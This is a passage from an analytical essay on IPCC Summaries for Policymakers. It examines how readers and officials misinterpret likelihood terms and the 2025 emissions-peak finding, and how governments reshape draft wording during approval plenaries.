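His proposal to stop the ranges from overlapping has a stronger case, because the overlap lets a delegate weaken "very likely" to "likely" without making the sentence false. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the EU, adapted the IPCC's scale and capped "likely" at 90%, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. On that scale the delegate's change would contradict the chapter, and the chapter's authors could refuse it under the consistency rule. But officials then see the same word used with different meanings. "Likely" covers 66–100% at the IPCC, 66–90% at EFSA and 60–90% at NATO.

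Budescu also suggested letting authors narrow the printed range when they know more, for example to "likely (65–75%)". The 2009 experiment supports this. In the group shown narrower ranges, 39% of the ranges people gave fell inside the official ones, compared with 22% in the group shown the full ranges. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviewed this research and found that all of it criticised using words alone. But the IPCC's guidance does not require a range beside every term.

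### The same words in Chinese

The IPCC publishes its reports in the six official languages of the UN, so translators have to find a term for each step of the scale. In *Lost in translation?*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) compared readers in Britain and China. Their first study used 110 psychology students in London and 84 in Shandong. For the second, they approached 80 people in Hyde Park and 105 in a park in Jinan. Participants saw each term without a surrounding sentence or a table of definitions, and gave the probability they thought it implied.

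Both groups of Chinese participants gave "very likely" a median of 70% and "likely" a median of 50%, which makes "likely" the same as "about as likely as not". Among the students, 37% of the British and 6% of the Chinese put all seven terms in the IPCC's order. Among the participants in the parks, 20% of the British and 9% of the Chinese did. British readers also made mistakes, and one was overheard reasoning that "exceptionally unlikely" deserved a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

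Harris and colleagues also found that the Chinese version of AR4 mistranslated "unlikely" with a word meaning "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero. An error like this undoes whatever care the plenary took over the English wording.

These results are limited because people saw the words without context, and a full sentence about heatwaves might have helped them interpret the words. The samples also came from one city in each country. But the 2014 study used full sentences and still found misreadings in every language it covered, so the problem does not depend on the design Harris and colleagues used. They recommend printing numbers with the words, because a numerical range needs no translation.

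### What "unlikely" suggests besides a number

Two phrases can convey the same probability and still leave different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "a small probability" in eight experiments with 4,150 people. In the first two, participants put "unlikely" at 19% and 24% on average, well inside the IPCC's range and only a few points above the alternatives. Both averages were below the median of 33% in the 2009 experiment. Most of the sentences with "unlikely" in that experiment contained a second negative, so they may have misled people after all.

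The phrases directed attention differently. Participants completed a sentence about a possible flood by choosing a reason. After "it is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because", 91% chose a reason why it would stay dry, such as its distance from the river. The share choosing such a reason was 43% after "there is a small probability" and 21% after "there is a small possibility".

The word "unlikely" also made the science sound more disputed. In the fifth experiment, 802 people read one of four versions of an IPCC projection and estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it.

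| Wording of the projection | Scientists thought to agree, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| It is unlikely global warming will reach 3°C | 42 |
| There is a small probability global warming will reach 3°C | 59 |
| There is a 10–33% probability global warming will reach 3°C | 62 |
| It is likely that global warming will not reach 3°C | 40 |

Juanchich and colleagues conclude that negative terms undermine the perceived consensus, but readers' prior beliefs could also explain the effect. Someone who believes that scientists expect severe warming, and then reads that 3°C is "unlikely", could reasonably infer that many scientists would disagree with such a reassuring statement. The sixth experiment fits this explanation, since for temperature the wording had a large effect on perceived agreement when the projected warming was lower than people expected and no significant effect when it was higher.

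The evidence on attention is more relevant to governments, which must often prepare for events that will probably not happen. A summary that calls a climate sensitivity above 6°C "very unlikely" may lead readers to think of reasons to ignore that possibility. Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier study with a computer game, in which people were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told it had "a small probability". In their own experiments, the wording affected stated concern in the sixth but not in the fifth.

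AR6 already uses "likely" 26 times as often as "unlikely", partly because a sentence can describe the probable outcome instead of the improbable one. The last row of the table suggests that using "likely" does not help if the sentence still needs a "not".

### Whether officials read differently

Nearly all of these experiments tested members of the public, who read isolated sentences, had nothing at stake and could not ask anyone what a word meant. Officials who work on climate policy see the terms every week and can consult scientists. Delegates to an approval plenary spend days arguing over the terms. Both groups may well read the scale better than a volunteer in Illinois, but nobody has run the 2009 experiment on them. Juanchich and colleagues list policymakers among the groups that still need testing.

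Expertise alone does not seem to be enough, since many of the IPCC experts whom Kause and colleagues surveyed also departed from the official ranges. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, found that 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One explanation is that avalanches are rare, so a forecaster may regard even a 10% chance as high. Officials might do the same with rare disasters.

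Long experience may not correct such differences either. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that people mostly interpret a given term the same way each time they see it but differ widely from one another. An adviser who takes "likely" to mean 60% and a minister who takes it to mean 85% could work together for years without discovering the difference, since neither would notice an inconsistency.

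It is also unclear how much the misreadings affect decisions. A government that would build a sea wall at a 95% probability would probably build it at 86% too. Mistakes at the lower end could matter more. Someone who reads "very unlikely" as 33% might spend heavily on a risk that the IPCC puts below 10%, leaving less money for other things.

These experiments also cover only a small part of the vocabulary in a recent SPM, which uses confidence grades far more often than likelihood terms. The IPCC assigns no official number to "medium confidence" for scoring a reader's interpretation. Researchers have concentrated on terms that do have official numbers.

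### The peak "at the latest before 2025"

Readers can also misunderstand a sentence with no probability word in it. The best-known case comes from the AR6 SPM on mitigation, which governments approved in April 2022. The summary draws on pathways, computer-modelled accounts of how emissions might develop. In the pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, global emissions peak "between 2020 and at the latest before 2025".

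The 2025 date comes from the models, which generally calculate emissions in five-year steps and so give figures for 2020, 2025 and 2030 but not for the years in between. If the figure for 2025 is lower than the one for 2020, emissions peaked at some point before 2025, but the exact year is unknown. *In-depth Q&A* (Chandrasekhar, Dunne and colleagues, 2022) adapts a table from the SPM that gives the peak for this group of 97 pathways as "2020-2025", with every pathway peaking before 2025. The year 2025 is the end of that interval, and the model results gave no evidence that emissions could keep growing until then.

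The rest of the SPM makes that reading implausible. In the same pathways, greenhouse gas emissions in 2030 are 43% below their 2019 level. If emissions start at the 2019 level in 2020 and fall steadily, they have to drop by about 5.5% a year. If they stay at that level until 2025, they have to drop by nearly 11% a year for the next five years, and by more if they grow in the meantime.

The date does not distinguish 1.5°C from 2°C well either. The table gives the same median interval, 2020 to 2025, for the pathways likely to keep warming below 2°C, although some of these peak later in the decade. The 1.5°C and 2°C pathways differ more in how fast emissions fall after the peak, which is harder to put in a headline.

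Journalists turned the end of the interval into a deadline. Axios' *Major UN climate change report* (2022) said that carbon dioxide emissions "would have to peak by 2025" and noted that it was already 2022. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report now or never if world is to stave off climate disaster*, a review of the coverage, lists the Guardian, the Times, New Scientist and the South China Morning Post among the publications that highlighted a peak "by 2025". The SPM described what happens in a set of modelled pathways, but these news reports presented it as something the world must do by a certain date. They also changed "before 2025" to "by 2025", which could be taken to include 2025 itself.

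Citepa's *Dossier de fond*, a briefing from the French organisation that compiles emissions data, pointed out in May 2022 that the phrase about having three years left to act, common in the media, does not appear in the IPCC's report. Such a deadline seems to allow emissions to keep growing for three more years, and it also suggests that acting after the deadline is pointless. The briefing objected to the second idea, noting that every tenth of a degree matters.

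Some IPCC authors had encouraged the simpler version. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* (Kenny and Geese, 2025) collects their remarks from the days around publication. One lead author called the finding "a bit of a bombshell". Another told BBC News that emissions had to peak before 2025 and fall very rapidly "after that", which a listener could easily take to mean the fall begins in 2025. Jim Skea, then a co-chair of Working Group III, was clearer and called for "immediate and deep" reductions.

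Later that April, BBC News published a second article, headlined "Climate change: key UN finding widely misinterpreted". Scientists who had worked on the report told the BBC that emissions needed to fall immediately, and that the 2025 date reflected the models' five-year steps. Almost a year later, the research institute Climate Analytics (2023) still wrote that global emissions "have to peak before 2025", though it explained that poorer countries' emissions could rise for longer.

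The sentence had passed the longest approval session the IPCC had ever held, with more than 150 hours of online meetings. It is consistent with the underlying report, and no government blocked it. But the IPCC's procedures do not require anyone to test a sentence on readers who were not in the meeting. After going through a paragraph with the authors, delegates know what it is supposed to mean, which makes it hard for them to notice other ways to read it.

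### What British MPs thought the date was

Kenny and Geese then tested whether politicians knew the finding. The polling company Savanta put their question to 100 members of the UK House of Commons in September and October 2023, and Survation put it to 2,002 members of the British public that November and December. Respondents were told that a 2022 IPCC report had given a timescale by which global emissions must peak to limit warming to 1.5°C. They chose from six years, every fifth year from 2025 to 2050, and could guess.

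| Year chosen | Share of MPs |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 14.9% |
| 2030 | 30.8% |
| 2035 | 23.3% |
| 2040 | 11.7% |
| 2045 | 3.0% |
| 2050 | 16.3% |

Just under 15% of MPs and of the public chose 2025, which Kenny and Geese counted as correct. About 17% would have chosen it if everyone had picked a year at random. Over 30% of each group chose 2040 or later. Kenny and Geese suggest that people who answered 2050 were thinking of Britain's net zero target for that year. Many of those who answered 2030 may have been thinking of countries' 2030 targets. If so, these MPs know the main dates in climate policy but mix up what they refer to.

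Labour MPs were more likely than Conservative MPs to choose 2025, the correct answer (27% compared with 8.5%). The same was true of people who had voted for the two parties in 2019 (20% compared with 8.5%). Conservatives were more likely to choose 2050, which 21% of their MPs and 26% of their voters did. The sample had only 32 Labour and 51 Conservative MPs, so roughly nine Labour MPs and four Conservatives answered correctly. The difference among voters is in the same direction and is based on a much larger sample.

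Surveys in Canada, Chile and Germany produced similar results, with the share of correct answers as low as 10% in Germany. Younger people gave answers closer to 2025 in all four countries. So did people who worried more about climate change and people less inclined to believe in conspiracies, except in Chile.

The survey's correct answer, 2025, does not distinguish MPs who understood the finding from those who misread it. More than a year before the fieldwork, scientists involved in the report had publicly rejected the common reading that emissions could go on rising until 2025. Kenny and Geese cite the BBC article with "widely misinterpreted" in its headline, but only as evidence that the finding was "key". An MP who believed that emissions could safely grow until the end of 2024 would have chosen 2025 and been marked right. So would an MP who knew that emissions should already be falling,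 because 2025 was the earliest year on offer. The share of MPs who understood the finding could therefore be well below 15%.

The correct answer was also at one end of the list, so the survey could not record an underestimate. This makes the paper's conclusion that MPs "overwhelmingly overestimate" the time left less informative than it sounds. The broader result holds despite both problems, because more than half of the MPs chose 2035 or later, which no reading of the SPM supports.

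The survey is still the closest thing to a test of the IPCC's intended readers, but MPs had to recall a headline from 18 months earlier, without the document or an adviser at hand. It also left out ministers, the MPs with the most civil servants to brief them. Savanta does not invite ministers because they are not allowed to express opinions that differ from government policy.

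## What changes between the draft and the approved text

Readers of an SPM see only the wording that governments approved, but researchers can compare it with the government review draft to find out what changed in the last months before publication. For a long time, scientists' published accounts of those changes were mostly anecdote and recollection. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) was the first thorough comparison.

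They counted the words, figures and tables in the government review draft and the final text of the eight SPMs of AR4 and AR5, four from each cycle. The word counts exclude text in figures and tables. For the AR5 SPM on impacts and adaptation, they also had the version that its authors wrote after reading governments' comments but before the plenary. This let them separate the authors' revisions from those made in the plenary, and they sorted every revision by purpose.

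### Growth and deletion

All eight SPMs grew, by between 17% and 53%. The average AR4 summary went from 5,572 words to 7,270, and the average AR5 summary from 8,309 to 10,518. Any delegation can hold up a sentence, and it seems to be easier to satisfy an objector by adding words than by removing them.

A summary can grow overall even when revisers cut much of the draft, so Mach and colleagues also divided the number of words deleted by the number added. Suppose a draft of 1,000 words ends up at 1,200. If the revisers cut 50 words and added 250, the ratio is 0.2. If they cut 400 and added 600, the final length is the same, but the ratio is 0.67.

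The share of the draft that was deleted equals *gF*/(1 − *F*), where *g* is the growth rate and *F* is the deletion ratio. The last column of the table shows this share, calculated from the published figures.

| SPM | Growth | Words deleted ÷ words added | Deleted words as a share of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR4 Working Group I | 25% | 0.07 | 2% |
| AR4 Working Group II | 17% | 0.47 | 15% |
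| AR4 Working Group III | 53% | 0.11 | 7% |
| AR4 Synthesis Report | 31% | 0.17 | 6% |
| AR5 Working Group I | 20% | 0.13 | 3% |
| AR5 Working Group II | 25% | 0.12 | 3% |
| AR5 Working Group III | 27% | 0.33 | 13% |
| AR5 Synthesis Report | 35% | 0.09 | 3% |

The AR4 Working Group II and AR5 Working Group III summaries are the only two SPMs that ended up with fewer figures than they started with. The AR5 summary, which covers mitigation, lost three figures (ten panels in total) that showed emissions by region or income group, because governments could not agree on them.

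Published accounts describe both plenaries as unusually tense, and the tension may have caused the cuts. But Mach and colleagues point out that the authors may already have rewritten much of the draft before delegates arrived, and the unfamiliar text could have caused the tension. The ratio can't show which happened because it combines the authors' revisions with the plenary's. Either way, Mach and colleagues accept that deletions on this scale may have distorted the summaries.

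The other six SPMs kept nearly all of their length. When Working Group I's AR5 summary came out in 2013, the group's co-chair Thomas Stocker said that "the essence of this was not changed" (Scientific American, 2013). A loss of about 3% of the words is compatible with that, but deleting a single word can change a finding from "very likely" to "likely".

The ratio probably also understates how much was rewritten. Mach and colleagues appear to have calculated it from the net change in each paragraph, so a paragraph that lost 40 words and gained 40 others would count as unchanged. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (2016) describes a method that would catch such replacements. It finds the smallest number of edits that turn one text into the other, using the kind of algorithm biologists use to compare DNA. No published study seems to have tried it on SPMs.

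### Passages that governments cared about most

Mach and colleagues also measured passages in the AR5 summaries that earlier accounts had singled out as politically sensitive.

| Passage | Words in the draft | Words in the approved text |
|---|---|---|
| Working Group I: the warming "hiatus" | 54 | 128 |
| Working Group I: observed temperature rise | 132 | 217 |
| Working Group I: cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 |
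| Working Group II: global economic impacts | 113 | 259 |
| Working Group II: box on Article 2 of the UN climate convention | 445 | 593 |
| Working Group II: transformation | 163 | 153 |
| Working Group III: approaches to mitigation, including ethics | 911 | 1,027 |
| Working Group III: international cooperation | 677 | 233 |
| Synthesis Report: box on Article 2 of the UN climate convention | 156 | 0 |

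Disputes over two topics already in the news ended in longer explanations. The passage on the "hiatus", an apparent slowdown in surface warming after 1998, more than doubled in length, while the SPM as a whole grew by a fifth. The press had covered the hiatus heavily before the plenary. The passage on economic impacts, which journalists had written about from a leaked draft, also more than doubled. But when governments could not agree on the section on international cooperation, about two-thirds of it was deleted.

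The two boxes on Article 2 are the most informative pair. Article 2 sets the convention's aim of preventing dangerous human interference with the climate, so a summary of the evidence on it bears directly on the negotiations. In March 2014 governments approved Working Group II's box, which grew by a third. Seven months later they removed the Synthesis Report's box entirely. The topic's sensitivity cannot by itself explain the difference. Mach and colleagues think that how the scientists chairing a session run it matters a good deal. This is plausible, though Chris Field, one of the paper's four authors, co-chaired the working group whose box survived.

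Mach and colleagues picked these passages because people had already written about them, so they are not a random sample. A sensitive sentence that delegates quietly weakened would probably not be on the list. The word counts also don't show whether the additions helped. The 74 extra words on the hiatus could explain why a short trend is a poor guide to a long one, or obscure that point with qualifications.

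### Why the authors and the plenary made changes

The summary on impacts and adaptation went through 886 revisions between the government review draft and the final text. The authors made 598 of them before the plenary, and the other 288 came during it. Mach and colleagues counted revisions at the smallest practical scale, so one sentence could contain several. They assigned each revision up to two purposes from a list of eleven, and the table gives the nine most common purposes.

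| Purpose | Share of purposes, authors' revisions | Share of purposes, plenary revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Emphasis | 9% | 12% |
| Comprehensiveness | 8% | 15% |
| Typographical adjustment | 8% | 4% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |
| Balance | 3% | 5% |

Before the meeting, the authors mostly made the text clearer and more rigorous. In the meeting, more of the changes added examples or made findings more relevant to policy. The plenary made a third of the revisions but contributed 46% of the added length. The authors handled many of the requests by revising tables, and about half of the purposes assigned to those revisions were policy relevance or comprehensiveness. Delegates approved three long tables fairly quickly, perhaps because authors could add an example to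 a table without reopening the finding it illustrated.

Only a third of these changes took place in the plenary, the focus of most accounts of political interference. The authors made the other two-thirds after reading governments' written comments, so governments influenced those changes too.

The classification depends heavily on the judgement of people who had worked on the report. Field was co-chair of Working Group II, and Mach and Mastrandrea were among the editors of the volume. Mach assigned the purposes and checked them, and Freeman, as second coder, then queried them. They discussed every disagreement, but the article gives no figure for how often they initially agreed. Their familiarity with the report was useful, because an outsider comparing two versions of a phrase often cannot tell why it changed, but it also meant that they were assessing their own work. The paper declares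 no competing interests. Field told Inside Climate News, in *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, that the approval process is "a little jewel".

More fundamentally, the list of purposes has no category for changes that protect a country's interests. If a delegation had a finding toned down because it was embarrassing, the coder would have to file the change under something like "emphasis", "balance" or "policy relevance". The percentages therefore cannot show that political changes were rare. Mach and colleagues also coded one of the easier sessions, with a deletion ratio of only 0.12, and nobody has done the same for the AR5 summary on mitigation. However, Mach and colleagues published the full list of revisions with their codes, so an outside team could reclassify them using different purposes.

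### The dispute over readability

A longer text with more examples could be easier or harder to read. Barkemeyer, Dessai and colleagues (2016), in *Linguistic analysis of IPCC summaries for policymakers and associated coverage*, concluded that SPMs are very hard to read and that the plenary often makes them worse. They used the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

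Score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. A text with 25 words per sentence and two syllables per word scores about 12. The SPMs published between 1990 and 2014 averaged 20, while tabloid articles about them averaged 50. The AR5 summary on mitigation scored 6.7, the lowest of more than a thousand texts in the study.

Barkemeyer and colleagues compared the government drafts of the eight AR4 and AR5 SPMs with the approved texts and found that the score fell in five and rose in three. The average change was not statistically significant. They also read accounts of the plenaries in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, an independent reporting service that attends them. According to these accounts, the sessions where the score fell were tense and the others were cooperative.

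Mach and colleagues applied the same formula to the same eight SPMs and found that the score rose in four and fell in four. The two teams disagree about the direction for three of them: Working Group I in both cycles and Working Group III in AR4. They disagree because they prepared the text differently. An SPM paragraph usually ends with a string of chapter references in brackets, which a computer counts as words even though readers skip them. Mach and colleagues removed these references. They also removed all text from figures and tables, which the other team's files included in some versions but not in others. Their method is better, because a change in the number of references should not count as a change in readability.

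The correction also weakens the link between readability and political mood. With the revised scores, the summaries from two of the five tense sessions became easier to read, and one from a cooperative session became harder. Mood and readability then match in five of eight cases, about what chance would produce. Both teams calculated that the AR5 summary on mitigation became harder to read.

The teams also chose different texts for comparison. Barkemeyer and colleagues used newspapers and the news pages of *Nature* and *Science*. Mach and colleagues used professionally edited summaries from the World Bank and the US National Climate Assessment, which are a fairer comparison for a document meant to list findings. They added five measures from Coh-Metrix, a program that analyses features such as how well sentences connect and how concrete the words are. Most SPMs became more cohesive between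 draft and approval. Connecting words make sentences longer, so a change that helps a reader follow the argument can lower the Flesch score.

Mach and colleagues conclude that SPMs are as readable as the edited summaries "for multiple metrics". This is true but generous, because four of the eight final SPMs scored well below the edited summaries on the Flesch scale, and seven used much more abstract wording. The exception was Working Group II's AR5 summary, whose authors had taken particular care in editing the language. Both teams suggest bringing in professional communicators, which Mach and colleagues would do mainly before the plenary.

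Neither team asked anyone to read an SPM. Amelung, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, noted that nobody yet knew how low readability affects what readers understand or whether they trust the text. A readability formula would give "very unlikely" and "very probably" similar scores, and it cannot detect a misreading like the one over the 2025 emissions peak.

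### One sentence in three versions

Gabriel Chan, who had worked on the AR5 mitigation report, told Inside Climate News that Mach and colleagues' study lacked "one really important piece", an examination of how well the summaries represent the full reports. Counting words cannot show this, but comparing successive versions of a sentence at least shows whether its meaning changed. The 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming is a good example.

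*Summary for Policy Makers* (Allen, Babiker et al., 2018), the government review draft of June 2018, discusses what developing countries need in order to act on climate change. *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* (Bose and Raman, 2018) gives the wording that the report's authors brought to the plenary that autumn and the wording that governments approved. Bose and Raman write for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, but they print both versions in full.

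| Version | Role of international support | Length without the confidence grade |
|---|---|---|
| Government review draft, 4 June | Action in developing countries "requires international resources" | 24 words |
| Draft at the start of the plenary, 30 September | International cooperation "can support" action | 31 words |
| Approved text, 6 October | International cooperation "is a critical enabler" | 44 words |

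The sentence grew longer at each stage. The authors first weakened its claim by replacing a requirement with a possibility, and the plenary strengthened it again after more than seven hours of discussion. The US delegation objected that nothing in the report suggested finance and technology were required to reach 1.5°C, although the authors had come close to saying so in their June draft. Someone who compared only the June and October texts would see a slight softening and wrongly attribute it to the plenary.

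All three versions carry the grade "high confidence". The grade cannot mean the same thing each time, because it takes much less evidence to show that cooperation can help than to show that it is necessary. "Critical enabler" falls between the two, and it isn't clear what evidence would count against it.

The June draft also had a neighbouring sentence in which international funding "can support" local change. The authors may have merged the two sentences, perhaps to save space, rather than deliberately weakened one. But they revised the draft after governments had commented on it, the stage when they anticipate objections. Amelung and colleagues, one of whom was a lead author of AR5's health chapter, suggest that repeated rounds of criticism lead authors to avoid clear statements.

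Other changes in the same SPM made it more accurate. In June the authors wrote with high confidence that ecosystems would be transformed on 13% of the world's land area at 2°C, and on about half as much at 1.5°C. By September they had lowered their confidence to medium. In the plenary, developing countries pointed out that the study behind the finding had compared 1°C with 2°C, and that the figure for 1.5°C was interpolated. The approved text gives 4% at 1°C and 13% at 2°C, with a range for each, before stating that the area at risk is about half as large at 1.5°C as at 2°C, so readers can see where the estimate comes from.

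India and other developing countries also objected that the draft gave the remaining carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit, without mentioning past emissions. The approved paragraph keeps the same estimates of the remaining budget but adds that emissions up to 2017 had used up about 2,200 billion tonnes of the total budget for 1.5°C. The addition served these countries' interests, since richer countries produced most of the past emissions, but it was also accurate and relevant, which shows that a politically motivated change need not distort the text.

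Authors then edited the chapters to fit the approved wording. The IPCC's *Changes to the Underlying Scientific-Technical Assessment* (2018) lists these edits over 16 pages and states that none alters a substantive finding.

Comparing the three versions does not show what the authors had already left out of the first. When the report came out, Bob Ward, a policy director at the London School of Economics, complained in a comment published by LSE (2018) that the SPM omitted migration, conflict and potential tipping points. The June draft does not mention these topics by name either, though it does warn of unstable ice sheets, so delegates did not delete them in October. The authors may have thought the evidence too weak, run out of space or expected trouble, but a comparison that starts with the government review draft cannot show which.

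### Comparisons for AR6

Nobody seems to have repeated Mach and colleagues' analysis for AR6, although much of the material is public. The IPCC's *Downloads* page for the mitigation report, for example, includes the SPM draft that went to governments, their comments and the authors' responses.

Journalists have made less systematic comparisons, mostly of the Synthesis Report's SPM, which governments approved in March 2023. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* collects several of them. Axios reporters found the clearest case in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The draft stated that electricity from solar panels and wind "is now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions". After Saudi Arabia objected strongly, the approved sentence stated only that keeping high-emission systems "may, in some regions and sectors,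 be more expensive" than switching to low-emission ones.

The new sentence no longer names solar, wind or fossil fuels. It replaces "many regions" with "some regions and sectors" and turns a statement of fact into a possibility. The new wording is still consistent with the original finding, so the consistency rule gives authors little help in resisting it. By Mach and colleagues' measure, the change would count as an expansion because the new sentence is two words longer.

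The evidence on meat is weaker. The journalist Michael Thomas reported that a draft leaked in 2021 credited plant-based diets with cutting emissions by up to 50% compared with an average Western diet, and that the 2023 summary left this out. ZNetwork's *How Meat and Fossil Fuel Producers Watered Down the Latest IPCC Report*, a repost of Thomas's article, cites documents in which Argentina and Brazil asked for references to plant-based diets to be removed. The requests are good evidence of what the two governments wanted, but the leaked draft belonged to the mitigation report, while the 2023 summary covers all three working groups. The sentence could therefore have been dropped at any of several stages, and for other reasons, such as lack of space. The government review draft of the 2023 summary would show whether the sentence was still there for delegates to remove.

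## What observers saw in the approval meetings

Comparing drafts can show that a sentence changed, but not who asked for the change or how the authors answered. People who have watched the plenaries can supply some of that information.

### Who may watch

Approval plenaries are open only to accredited people, including some reporters. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023), an account of the meeting that approved the AR6 Synthesis Report, names the countries behind most of the requests made in the hall. It does not cover the discussions in contact groups and huddles. In many entries, several countries object to a paragraph, the chair sends it to a contact group, and days later the plenary approves it without further comment.

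Observer organisations also attend, and 121 registered for that session. They include environmental groups, Indigenous peoples' bodies, UN agencies and the oil exporters' organisation OPEC. Observers may speak, and authors sometimes take up their suggestions. When the UN human rights office asked for the text to describe long-term planning as inclusive, the authors swapped in a sentence that did.

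In *Inside the IPCC* (2024), the social scientists O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues describe AR6 from within. Governments gave the team access in 2018, and until then the IPCC had never let researchers observe its authors' meetings. The team attended twelve of these meetings, conducted more than 200 interviews and watched the three working groups' approval plenaries over Zoom. It had no official access to the groups drafting the SPMs, but some of those groups let the researchers in anyway.

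De Pryck, whose study of plenaries from 2014 to 2022 supplied the flowchart of a sentence's progress, is one of the book's four authors, so the two accounts are not independent. The team interviewed mainly report authors, IPCC leaders and staff, so the interviewees' explanations of why a delegation behaved as it did usually come from people who were not delegates.

### How delegates argue and authors answer

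De Pryck describes the sessions as involving much arguing, a great deal of compromising and some bargaining. Delegates object that a statement is unclear, inaccurate, unbalanced, irrelevant to policy or too prescriptive, or that it breaks with procedure. A delegate protecting a national interest has to object on one of these grounds.

Delegates can only use findings from the chapters, but these are long enough to give them plenty to choose from. Much of the dispute is therefore about which true statements come first and which others must accompany them. In an unusually open example from the 2023 session, Germany and France wanted a paragraph on carbon dioxide removal (taking the gas back out of the air) to mention how hard it is to do. Saudi Arabia replied that it would then require similar language about the feasibility of solar power and other renewables elsewhere in the report. The authors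 kept the limits of removal out of that paragraph, saying that a later one covered them.

According to O'Reilly and colleagues, the working groups held webinars with governments before the AR6 plenaries to find out what they would contest, and IPCC authors met to plan replies and draft fallback wordings. During the session, the authors had to propose new text on the spot while following Slack messages, several versions of the SPM and the underlying report.

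The authors' main defence is the rule that they "hold the pen". Governments can propose wording, but the authors decide whether the evidence supports it. The 2023 record shows them using this rule often. They turned down a request from Mexico and Chile to mention cuts in black carbon, or soot, because nobody had assessed it for the future scenarios. When Ecuador questioned a "high confidence" grade, the chair reminded delegates that the grades were for the authors to decide. Sometimes authors go further, and De Pryck recounts that a threat to resign saved a paragraph on climate justice in the AR5 Synthesis Report.

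The consistency rule does not always protect a well-supported finding. One author told O'Reilly and colleagues that some governments had pressed the team into moderating conclusions that the evidence supported, and that the team may have given in too much. The author did not identify the sentences involved.

A dispute in February 2022 ended with the finding intact but surrounded by caveats. Working Group II's draft SPM warned of the damage from overshoot, in which warming passes 1.5°C and later falls back. China objected that there was too little data on overshoot to assess its impacts, and that the text singled out 1.5°C. A contact group met over four days without agreement. Back in the plenary, China stood alone, and someone suggested recording its dissent in a footnote. Delegates disagreed over whether to name the country and settled on changes to one paragraph instead:

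- The paragraph now opens by acknowledging that model-based assessments of overshoot are limited.
- A footnote explains why the authors have high confidence despite limited evidence specific to overshoot.
- The text refers to additional warming, "e.g., above 1.5°C", so that 1.5°C becomes one example among others.

The headline statement above the paragraph still includes a high-confidence warning of additional severe risks beyond 1.5°C. The outcome is convoluted, as O'Reilly and colleagues say. But with the first two changes, readers can see something true about the evidence that the draft had not made plain, whatever China's reasons for raising it.

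### Who speaks, and who can stay

About 40 of the 195 member governments took an active part in the AR6 approvals. Interviewees told O'Reilly and colleagues that a few delegations slowed the sessions on purpose. A government may speak as often as it likes, and nothing passes until everyone agrees, so a delegation with enough stamina can wait for concessions. One author said of the late hours, "at 4 am you just say yes". The 2022 mitigation session ended more than 40 hours late, and its SPM grew by a third as participants settled disagreements by adding text.

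Developing countries often get the blame for delays. An author told O'Reilly and colleagues that these countries speak so much at the plenary to make up for having less influence over the chapters, which richer countries can shape through the scientists who write them. If that is right, cutting the time for interventions would mostly silence governments that had little say earlier.

Hermansen (2026), in *Mapping and quantifying engagement levels of governments in IPCC approval meetings*, tested whether the same few delegations dominate throughout. The study introduces a way of measuring governments' engagement by topic from text. It uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with related meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists, *a* and *b*, is the cosine of the angle between them:

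cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The value is near 1 for closely related words and near 0 for words that have little to do with each other. A program can therefore find passages on a topic even when speakers use different terms for it.

Hermansen applied the method to two topics from AR6: carbon management, which includes capturing and removing carbon dioxide, and nature-based solutions, such as restoring wetlands to reduce flooding. Governments' engagement differed between the topics, so the view that a few large delegations dominate every item needs qualifying. The observation that most governments say little still holds, because forty countries can do nearly all the talking while different ones lead on different topics.

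The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of 2023 fits this. Saudi Arabia, Germany, France and Norway kept returning to carbon removal. Small island states such as Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Antigua and Barbuda took the lead on losses and damages from climate change. The reporters concluded that no single delegation had dominated. However, India and Saudi Arabia intervened on a very wide range of subjects, and two topics are too few to show how often such breadth matters. Frequent engagement also doesn't prove influence, because a country can speak many times without changing anything.

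Holding the meetings online did not remove the inequalities. Bayer (2024), in *Government participation in virtual negotiations*, compared delegation sizes in AR5 and AR6 and related attendance to engagement during AR6. Governments registered larger delegations for the virtual sessions but did not necessarily intervene more. Time differences reduced engagement, especially for countries in the Pacific, East Asia and Latin America, whose delegates often worked late at night or early in the morning.

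Meeting in person has a different drawback. The 2023 session in Interlaken, Switzerland, was due to end on a Friday but finished 49 hours late. Most delegates from developing countries had left by Saturday night because they could not change their travel plans. The secretariat offered to help them stay, but almost none could. The African delegates had already gone when Brazil's delegate announced on Sunday that he had to leave, which left nobody from South America.

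The delegates who remained agreed informally to change the text only where they had to. When the authors proposed dropping small island states from a list of vulnerable regions, Norway, the US and others objected that too few of those states were still there to respond. This restraint limited the damage but depended on goodwill. Brazil and Mexico proposed scheduling longer meetings or paying for a second delegate from each developing country, either of which would address the cause.

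### The carbon budget in 2013

A delegation that holds out does not always win. Lahn (2020), in *Changing climate change*, used drafts, review comments, meeting reports and interviews with scientists to trace how the carbon budget entered AR5. The idea rests on a nearly linear relationship:

Warming ≈ *k* × total carbon dioxide emitted so far

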